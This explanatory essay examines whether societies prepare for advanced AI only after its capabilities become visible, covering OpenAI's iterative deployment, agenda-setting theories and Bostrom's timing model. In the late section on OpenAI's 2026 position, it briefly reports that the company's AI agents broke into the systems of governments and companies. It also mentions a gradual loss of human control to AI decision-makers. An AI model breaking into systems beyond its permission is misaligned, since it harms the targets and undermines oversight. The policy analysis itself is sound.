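# Does society prepare for advanced AI only once its capabilities are visible?

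## What is the claim that societies prepare for AI only once they can see it?

Societal readiness for advanced AI is how well a society can understand, govern and withstand AI systems that approach or exceed human abilities. Many people who work on AI believe that this readiness grows mainly after the public, regulators and legislators have seen what the systems can do. On this view, forecasts prompt few people to act, and agencies hire, parliaments legislate and companies secure their networks mostly after they have seen a working system.

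AI companies use the claim to defend iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger systems, partly so that society can adjust to each before the next. Whether the claim is true also affects how much a delay would improve safety. If a society barely prepares for what it cannot see, five extra years before a dangerous system appears will help less than one might expect from a delay of that length. OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, has argued for a version of the claim in several public texts since 2023.

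### The four parts of readiness

Public understanding is what people outside the field know about what AI can do and where it fails. A voter has some of this understanding if they know that a recording of a candidate may be AI-generated and check where it came from before sharing it.

Governance capacity is the staff, expertise, legal powers and money that let public bodies assess AI and act on what they find. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates the most advanced models, lacked part of this capacity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) noted that the institute had not received access to those models before their release.

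Law in force means rules that already bind someone, such as a criminal ban on election interference that covers synthetic recordings. This part of readiness does not include bills, such as the US Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, which proposed to keep humans involved in certain nuclear decisions.

Practical defences are the technical and organisational measures that limit damage. DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's advanced research agencies for defence and health, funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack because they expected that AI capable of finding software flaws would spread.

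One of these parts can be far ahead of another. Bernardi and colleagues point to smoking, where the law took decades to catch up after the harm was common knowledge. Anyone who says that a visible AI system "prepares" a society therefore has to say which part it improves.

The same paper divides the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: developers build a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures aimed at the first two steps change the AI itself or who can get it. Adaptation covers the other three, and takes as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. It can avoid the harmful use, defend against the first harm, or remedy the wider damage.

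The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write fraudulent emails, each tailored to one employee of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself with training, with software that flags suspicious messages, and by letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones can remedy some of the harm by reducing the value of what he sells to a foreign state. The paper applies the same scheme to larger dangers. For attacks on a power grid, it lists international agreements on prosecuting cyberterrorists (avoidance), AI tools that find and patch vulnerabilities (defence), and backup power for hospitals with drills for restarting the grid (remedy). For a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, it suggests limits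 on automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, audits of AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and powers to remove a harmful system from its role.

Some of these measures require far more knowledge of AI than others. A hospital generator works regardless of what cut the power, so a government could buy one without having seen any AI system, but a tool that detects synthetic video has to be trained on synthetic video. This suggests that the importance of visibility varies across the four parts, and even among practical defences.

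Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep adapting through a cycle of identifying and forecasting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Much of the information needed for forecasting can arrive early. Reports of how much computing power a developer is using can provide signs of new capabilities before a model exists, and tests can reveal dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company uses the model. Data on use and accidents come only later. Bernardi and colleagues accept that adaptation may be reactive or proactive. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time, but they do not treat release as the start of preparation.

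### Existing, visible and on release

People arguing about readiness often conflate whether a capability exists, whether it is visible and whether it has been released. A capability exists when some system has it, even if only the developer knows. It is visible when people other than the developer have seen it, used it or had it credibly demonstrated to them. It is released when customers or the public can use the system.

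GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met these conditions at different times. The company spent more than six months on safety work between the end of training and the public launch, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which also describes the practice of bringing in outside experts before a release. During those months, a small number of invited outsiders could examine the system but the public could not use it, so an account of readiness that begins at launch leaves out this earlier period.

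The opposite gap is also common, where a system has been released but most people don't know what it can do. Millions of people had access to AI when OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called the gap between what it could do and how most people used it "immense". The company wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, even though some systems could outperform the smartest humans in certain intellectual competitions.

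Visibility also depends on the audience and on the particular capability. A demonstration in a government laboratory may show a capability only to the twenty officials who matter most for a new rule. Legislators may learn about essay writing from a chatbot that a hundred million people try, but nothing about cyberattacks. People in rich countries have all lived with visible AI since 2022, so the remaining question is about capabilities that outsiders have not yet seen, and whether precursor systems, which show the same behaviour in milder form, are similar enough to prepare people for them.

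### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that societies prepare faster once they can see advanced AI systems. The strong form is that more time before then leaves them almost no better prepared.

Unlike the strong form of the claim, the weak form allows for substantial preparation before the relevant capability or a close precursor is visible. Let *v* be the readiness a society gains in a year when either is visible, and let *u* be what it gains in a year when neither is. The weak form is that *v* is greater than *u*, and the strong form is that *u* is close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 10 units. If *u* is 4, the weak form is true, yet ten years with neither visible still add 40 units, as much as four years with one visible. If *u* is 0.2, the same ten years add only 2 units.

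The evidence people usually offer for the premise, such as how quickly governments moved in the months after ChatGPT appeared, bears on *v*. A burst of activity after a visible event shows that *v* can be large, but to show that *u* is small, someone has to examine what public bodies, researchers and companies had built beforehand and how much of the later activity drew on it. A person can accept every account of officials first taking AI seriously in 2023 and still reject the strong form.

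The answer may also differ across the four parts of readiness. It would be unsurprising if ordinary people learned little about AI from forecasts while a small agency used the years before AI's capabilities were visible to train evaluators. The strong form of the claim would then be true for public understanding but false for governance capacity.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained why the company intended to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of operating them in the real world. He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition, he wrote, gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening,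 experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also lets people work out together what they want while the stakes are still fairly low. Altman added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it very hard to plan without real-world experience.

The claim combines three separate ones: developers learn from how people use their systems, people and institutions adjust to those systems, and regulation follows. Only the last two concern societal readiness, because a company could learn a great deal from watching misuse on its own servers while the society around it learned nothing.

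OpenAI's best evidence supports the claim about developers. The company gave outside programmers access to its models in June 2020, and *Language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported what it learned over the next two years. Misuse often took different forms from the ones its staff had feared most, and deployment exposed weaknesses in the existing tests of language models. The company could not have learned all of this by reasoning alone.

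The claim that people and institutions adjust has less support. In April 2023 OpenAI wrote that iterative deployment had brought various groups into the conversation about AI more effectively than if they had had no first-hand experience of the tools. This may well be right, but OpenAI offered no data for it, and nobody observed what would have happened without that experience. Altman made the same point to TIME in 2023, describing a responsibility to educate policymakers and the public and "to put technology out into the world so people can see it". The magazine judged that events had so far proved him right, since lawmakers had begun to discuss AI regulation seriously and the American and British governments had announced new initiatives within months of ChatGPT's release.

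OpenAI made the claim about regulation most prominently in that first year. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists three purposes for iterative deployment, which are to improve the company's understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. It no longer lists time to regulate. By that November, OpenAI was arguing that almost all uses of existing AI should face minimal additional regulatory burdens, and that typical regulation could not be expected to do much if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived at unprecedented speed. Given this later position, the 2023 argument should not be read as a promise that rules will catch up with each release.

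The argument also assumes that AI progress is continuous, as OpenAI's 2025 text made clear. In a discontinuous world, the company wrote, AI jumps from toy problems to changing the world in one step, and the only way to prepare is to practise for that moment by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second. Society's adjustment depends on continuity as much as the engineering does, because using a system that drafts emails prepares people for its successor only if the successor resembles it. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted that this would always hold. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses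 the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that the approach works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor.

In a footnote to the 2023 text, Altman wrote that AGI might arrive soon or late, and that the takeoff, the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, might be slow or fast. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the text with its footnotes on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives their reasons. An early start seemed to make coordination easier and would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could make progress sudden once someone found out how to use it. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

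This preference gives up years before AGI in exchange for years of gradual change after it arrives. It makes most sense to someone who thinks the earlier years are worth little, which is the strong form or close to it, though OpenAI does not state that view in the footnote and bases part of its case on coordination and computing power. The strong form is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote in 2025, that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to develop safeguards for behaviour it cannot yet observe in the real world, for instance by testing models in secure settings. OpenAI explicitly asserts only the weak form, and warns that planning is difficult without systems to look at.

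OpenAI has never presented release as unconditional. In the 2023 text, it said that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. Two years later it named some alternatives. It might deploy a risky model only in constrained environments, restrict it to trusted users, or release the AI's outputs but not the AI itself. Each of these would make a capability partly visible without a general release.

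### GPT-2 and the argument over what it taught

OpenAI first experimented with releasing a model in stages in February 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when it announced GPT-2. This language model could write verse and a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs. OpenAI published a smaller version and held back the full one, citing concern that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). A few news organisations got limited access to a demonstration.

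Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. Nolan recounts that some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication printed an open letter urging OpenAI to release the full model. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months, studied the risks and benefits between releases, and published the full model later that year.

Some preparation took place during these intervals. After six months, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated the model, and that no one had publicly released a version at the full size of 1,558 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two other teams, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the University of Washington, had adopted similar staged releases. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, research partners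 at Cornell, had studied how readers respond to synthetic text and found that it can convince them. GPT-2 is therefore an early case of some people preparing for a capability that was visible but not yet on general release. They were mostly researchers and other developers, so it would be a stretch to say that society at large prepared.

In a 2025 text, OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", which it attributed to its staff's belief at the time that AGI would come as a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the decisions about GPT-2, publicly disagreed. In remarks that Nolan reported, he wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for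 doing so. He also said that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden leaps.

Brundage also worried that the new account seemed to set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back. If the lesson of GPT-2 is that worrying early was an error, preparation should wait for visible harm. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a different lesson, that early caution is part of a method in which a company releases a little, checks what happens, and then releases more. Nobody knew in 2019 what effect GPT-2 would have on the world. It turned out to have little, but the point of releasing it in steps was to test that while OpenAI could still turn the model off.

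Brundage has the stronger argument. The 2025 text treats caution and gradual release as belonging to opposite worldviews, but in 2019 the same people practised both on GPT-2. Altman (2026) partly agreed in *Our principles*, writing that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" in retrospect but had led the company to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

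### OpenAI's position in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI restated the policy but added conditions that change the order of events for the most capable systems.

*Our principles*, published in April, gives the clearest recent statement of the claim about adjustment. Altman wrote that society needs to contend with each successive level of capability, understand it, integrate it and work out the way forward, which takes time and "cannot be done in a vacuum". He listed this under resilience, alongside proposals for defences that would work against any pathogen and for using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Iterative deployment would not be OpenAI's only safety strategy, and Altman also expected periods in which the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) contrasted the explicit commitment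 to building AGI safely in the company's 2018 charter with the new document's emphasis on what society must do.

In August OpenAI said it was holding back the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. In September Altman endorsed "pacing" AI development and accepted that focusing more on safety would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). In October he distinguished harms the world must accept from catastrophic risks it should not, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*.

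Altman still defended iterative deployment by name on 18 November, at the DealBook Summit in New York. By then, his company's AI agents had broken into the systems of governments and several companies, including Hugging Face. Altman called the incidents part of a learning process and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. This is about as strong as the claim about developers can get, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside the company was better prepared after the break-ins.

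Twelve days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say what that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

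In 2023, OpenAI's plan was to release systems first and adjust afterwards. For superintelligence, the plan is now to have safeguards in place before the next step up in capability. The change is smaller than it looks, because the thresholds limit how capable a system may become without changing the policy of stepwise release below them, and because the safeguards are mostly technical. Still, the rule requires someone to judge from existing systems whether safeguards will hold for one that does not yet exist. This is compatible with the weak form of the premise. It is compatible with the strong form only if today's models are similar enough to future ones for people to learn something about those from them, which is the assumption of continuous progress that OpenAI adopted in 2025.

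## Why would public institutions wait for something visible?

A diligent, well-informed public body can still leave a danger alone for years, because legislatures and ministers can debate only a few of the thousands of matters competing for their attention at a time. Political scientists trace this to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for the limits of time, information and attention under which people and organisations decide. The main theories of how issues reach governments build on this idea. They predict delay, but they also describe work that goes on while few people are paying attention. That work is relevant to whether *u*, the readiness a society gains in a year when nothing is visible, is close to zero.

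### Three streams and a policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he rejected the textbook sequence in which a policymaker notices a problem, civil servants draw up options and the policymaker picks the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe the three streams he proposed instead. In the "problem stream", attention turns to a condition that people have come to see as a problem. In the "policy stream", researchers, officials and interest groups work out proposals. In the "politics stream", a change of government or a swing in the national mood gives the people in power a reason to act. Major change needs all three to coincide during a short period called a policy window,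 and most windows close before anyone uses them.

Attention to a problem can jump within days, but a proposal usually has to circulate for much longer among specialists, who ask whether it would work, what it would cost, whether it fits their values and whether politicians and the public could accept it. Advocates therefore tend to prepare a solution first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney (2017) concludes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that once attention has suddenly shifted to a problem, it is too late to produce a new solution.

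British privatisation shows how much depends on the policy stream. The Conservative government elected in 1979 did not want to invest in nationalised industries, which gave it both a problem and a motive. But telecoms were technically easier to privatise than the railways, so the government sold a majority of British Telecom in 1984, while the railways stayed in public hands until the mid-1990s.

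Kingdon also observed that even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, early warnings and early drafts help determine whether a later event opens a policy window.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that found 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but they say few of these stay faithful to Kingdon's concepts. A scholar looking back at a law can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing government. The theory's claim that proposals take longer to develop than attention takes to shift is more specific, and it matters most here.

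### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who did most to turn the idea into a research programme, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. The events he studied are rare and harmful, and the public learns of them almost as soon as officials do, which leaves little time to manage the news. Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez et al., 2025) applies it to staged product launches, including ChatGPT's.

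Congress had debated a comprehensive law on liability for oil spills since the 1970s without enacting one. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska. The spill made the issue urgent, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often try to widen or contain the debate, and the outcome depends partly on who belongs to the policy community, the people who work on the issue all the time. In the United States, seismologists and engineers formed such a community around earthquakes and could use a disaster to prompt discussion of building standards. No equally organised group worked on hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief after they struck.

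An issue can reach the agenda without policy changing. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin measured both in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). A mass shooting in an American state raised the number of gun bills introduced there over the next year by about 15 per cent. They found no significant effect on laws that tightened gun restrictions, but states with Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws that loosened them after a shooting.

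In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021), Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years. Countries that suffered more disasters, or worse ones, were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk, once the researchers had accounted for income and the initial quality of those policies.

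Neither result gives a general success rate for focusing events. American gun politics is unusually partisan, and an average over 85 countries can hide cases where a flood did change a country's building code. But anyone who expects a visible AI accident to produce good regulation is relying on a mechanism that often fails. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later survey of the research on focusing events, also stresses that their effects vary over time and across policy domains. The readiness gained in a visible year, *v*, may therefore be large in one field and close to zero in another.

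### Long stability, short bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of American policy. In most fields, policy barely changed for years and then changed a lot in a short time, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium.

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones begin their explanation with how governments divide their work. Communities of specialists handle thousands of issues in parallel, mostly out of public view, while Congress and the president take up the prominent ones, a few at a time. Among the specialists, pressure for change usually meets counter-pressure, so policy shifts only at the margins. The paper compares this negative feedback to a thermostat, which turns up the heat when the temperature falls. When feedback turns positive, each change makes the next one more likely. Leaders talk about an issue because the public is concerned,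 the public grows more concerned because leaders are talking about it, and newcomers can overwhelm the group that used to control the policy.

American crime policy went through such a burst. The federal government played a modest part in it until the late 1960s, when press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to the specialists. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, say nobody can tell which of the three was the main cause, because each reinforced the others.

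Minor events can add up until they set off a burst, even without a disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to a sandpile on which someone drops grains slowly and steadily until one of them starts a landslide. American views of nuclear power may be an example. In 1955 Americans expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous, according to *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991). On that dating, opinion had turned before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the best-known failure of an American reactor. But reactors had already been running for years when opinion turned, so there was something to see.

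In the theory, major change requires a burst of attention, which partly supports the premise about readiness. Baumgartner and colleagues say clearly that a burst does not guarantee change, since opponents often weaken a reform when it comes up for decision. But the theory also describes specialists making small adjustments throughout the years when an issue gets little attention. For a new technology, those adjustments might include training a few evaluators, writing a technical standard or slightly widening an existing agency's remit. Someone who counted only major laws would miss these adjustments.

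### What happens after the alarm

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided the rise and fall of public attention to a domestic problem into five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed, though the problem may already be at its worst. A dramatic series of events then makes the public both frightened and confident that the country can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people begin to see what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them, such as the use of cars, which cause smog but let people get around. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest get bored, usually while a newer issue is emerging. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

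The limbo differs from the first stage because governments have usually created something in the meantime. Downs's example, quoted in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), is the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency of the American "War on Poverty". It kept running programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue, though with less money than the problem required.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67 per cent of its changes in one decade, and natural resources the least, with 29 per cent. The peaks came during the period of greatest public concern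 or just after it. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the years before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards.

That average covers very different cases. In welfare, Peters and Hogwood counted 11, 10 and 7 changes in the three decades before the peak of the 1960s and 25 in the period after it. In transport they counted 20, 19 and 20 before the peak and 22 after it, but the later period lasted more than twelve years, so the yearly rate had not risen. The counts also don't measure whether an organisation did any good, since a government can rearrange its offices without changing its policies. Still, they support Downs's claim that a burst of attention often creates institutions that outlast it, which is the part of his account that matters most for readiness.

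Public concern can also outlast public attention. The environment was Downs's own test case, and "pollution/ecology" did largely disappear from Americans' answers when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems. Yet Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of polls, concluded that support for environmental protection had been no "mere flash in the pan". The issue's salience had fallen, meaning that it got less attention, not that people worried about it less. Legislators respond to both attention and worry, but an issue with low salience gives them little reason to act this year rather than next.

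Downs thought the cycle applied to problems with three features: most people do not suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. AI probably has the first two at present. It has the third to a lesser degree because each new system can renew the excitement, so attention may return to AI more often than it did to poverty.

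### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

These theories all attribute delay to a lack of attention or political will. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that even a fully attentive government would have reason to hesitate. When a technology is young, a government can change the technology's course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched. Firms have invested in it, other technologies have been adapted to it and people have arranged their lives around it, so controlling it has become expensive and slow. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

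Collingridge illustrated how little people know in a technology's early years with a British royal commission on the motor car from the first decade of the twentieth century. The commission considered the most serious problem to be the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. A government could do something about dust because it was visible, but nobody could have predicted the larger effects of mass car ownership confidently enough to act on them.

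He illustrated entrenchment with leaded petrol. Oil companies had built their refineries, and carmakers their engines, around fuel that contained lead, so removing it meant changing both. The case also shows a limit of the dilemma, because some of the knowledge came early. Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial poisons, publicly warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when it had been on sale for only about two years. The industry disputed the warning, the willingness to act on it was lacking, and the United States did not finally ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

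Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they could correct later, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This meant finding mistakes quickly, limiting the damage from each one and avoiding commitments that would be hard to reverse. Iterative deployment has some of these qualities, since a company can withdraw a model that it still runs on its own servers. But it can also speed up entrenchment, because each release gives more firms and users a reason to oppose later restrictions, which makes it harder to act on what was learned from the release.

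The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, describes the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Governments can act early on weak evidence, or wait for strong evidence that may arrive too late. The first edition, from January 2025, warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible, if capabilities jumped suddenly. The 2026 edition keeps the term and adds that acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work.

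In both dilemmas, evidence is thin early on, but acting late is hard for different reasons. In Collingridge's version, a government that waits can still act, but with great difficulty, because it is working against an established industry. The evidence dilemma includes a worse case, in which the harm comes so soon after the first clear sign that there is no time to act. A government that fears entrenchment should keep its rules and purchases reversible, but if it fears a sudden leap, it also needs defences in place beforehand. The 2026 wording also applies entrenchment to regulation, which is a fair point against hasty laws, since people come to defend bad rules too.

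In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to improve the available evidence. It asked the panel for annual reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Such a panel can help governments learn what they don't know sooner, but the same governments that were hesitating before still decide how much evidence is enough.

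### What the theories predict for AI

If these theories hold for AI, public attention to it should jump soon after events that people can see for themselves, then fall well before anyone has solved the problem. People might stay worried even as their attention shifts, so fewer might name AI as the country's most important problem in one poll while most still say they are concerned about it in another poll that same year. New agencies and programmes should outlast the attention that led to them, though perhaps with less money than their founders expected.

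Most measures that pass in a policy window should predate it. They may be bills that failed in an earlier session, standards a technical body had already drafted, or powers an agency had long wanted. This counts against the strong form of the premise, because a law that passes six months after a striking demonstration may rest on five years of earlier work by specialists. Without that work, the same demonstration might have led only to speeches and a commission. Part of what looks like *v* is therefore a delayed effect of *u*, and AI proposals drafted before 2022 are the natural place to look for it.

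A defender of the strong form has two good replies. The first is that only a few people do this early work, so most of society learns nothing before the technology is visible. That may be true of public understanding, but a law can depend on a few dozen specialists. The second reply, which is harder to answer, is that a proposal written before the technology was visible may fit it badly, just as a rule about dust would have done little to prevent traffic deaths. Cairney and Zahariadis note that people often develop solutions for some other problem, or to justify a public organisation's work, and then look for a problem that suits the solution. Early drafting raises the chance that something passes in the window, but it does much less to ensure that the measure suits the danger.

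The theories also predict that governments will deal with the most visible harm before the largest one. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found that mass shootings account for a small share of gun deaths but had, per death, more than sixty times the effect of ordinary gun homicides on the number of bills introduced. Early AI laws would therefore probably target harms with a recognisable victim and a picture, such as fake sexual images of real people. There is no such picture of a gradual transfer of decisions to systems that nobody can properly check, or of a weapon that hasn't been built yet.

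## How much is a year of preparation worth with and without visible systems?

If societies prepare for advanced AI mostly after they can see it, the years before that may still be worth having, depending on how much danger a year of preparation removes and what is lost by waiting. One way to work this out is with a risk-reduction curve, which plots the risk that remains at the moment of a dangerous transition against the time spent preparing for it. The steeper the curve, the more risk another year removes.

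In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) used curves of this kind to ask how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. For many cases, he recommended moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it. Even if societies prepare only for what they can see, the arithmetic supports this advice only under certain assumptions.

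### The best date for a launch

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

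A more useful version of the model lets people wait while safety improves. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at *p*₀ and falls to *p*₀·e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* is the rate of safety progress. A rate of 0.2 removes about 18% of the remaining risk each year. During the wait, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 0.025 (1/40), which drops to *m*₁, about 0.000714 (1/1,400), after a successful launch. The launch date *T* that gives people the most expected years of life is

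*T* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now. Rearranging the formula gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This threshold is higher when progress is slow, because someone who gains little by waiting should accept more risk.

The best wait is longest when safety work reduces risk at a moderate rate. If the work is very fast, it is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. For an initial risk of 20%, Bostrom calculates that the best wait is 9.5 months if safety work removes 99% of the remaining risk each year, 2.6 years if it removes half, about eight months if it removes 10%, and zero if it removes 1%.

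Bostrom's rates describe how quickly technical safety researchers make an AI system less likely to cause a catastrophe, and he does not apply them to societal readiness. The formula applies to societal preparation only if each year of it also removes a constant share of the remaining risk. That assumption is a simplification, since a law has no effect until it comes into force. Nobody has measured how fast societal preparation reduces the risk from AI, so the rates in the examples below are illustrative.

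Suppose a society would face a 20% risk of catastrophe if superintelligence arrived today. If *r* is 0.02, roughly what the strong form of the premise implies for years without visible systems, the expression in brackets is 0.37 and people now alive do best if launch is immediate. If *r* is 0.2, the expression is 1.85 and they do best to wait about 3.1 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 11%. The first year of waiting reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 21 years when *r* is 0.02 and increases it by about 23 years when *r* is 0.2. These figures are large because success is worth so much in the model that one percentage point of risk is equivalent to 14 years of life.

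The waits also depend on how people value the future. With a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens Bostrom's best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to zero.

### Whose interests count

In this model, slow preparation is a reason to develop advanced AI sooner. This conclusion depends on leaving out people not yet born, and Bostrom says he has left the wider perspective for later work. His 2003 paper on delayed technological development showed that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

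In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this restriction and two others. Most of Bostrom's analysis measures only how long and how well people live, although people also care what happens to the world after they die, and it ignores consent. Häggström expects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom already answers part of this in his paper, where he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should quote the waiting times as advice.

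If only humanity's long-run survival matters, the calculation changes. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against a background risk of extinction from other causes, which a safe superintelligence would remove. Call the yearly background risk *h*. The chance of surviving until year *t* and then launching safely is

e^(−*ht*) · (1 − *p*₀·e^(−*rt*))

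People should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers it. Ordinary deaths no longer affect the result, because humanity can survive them.

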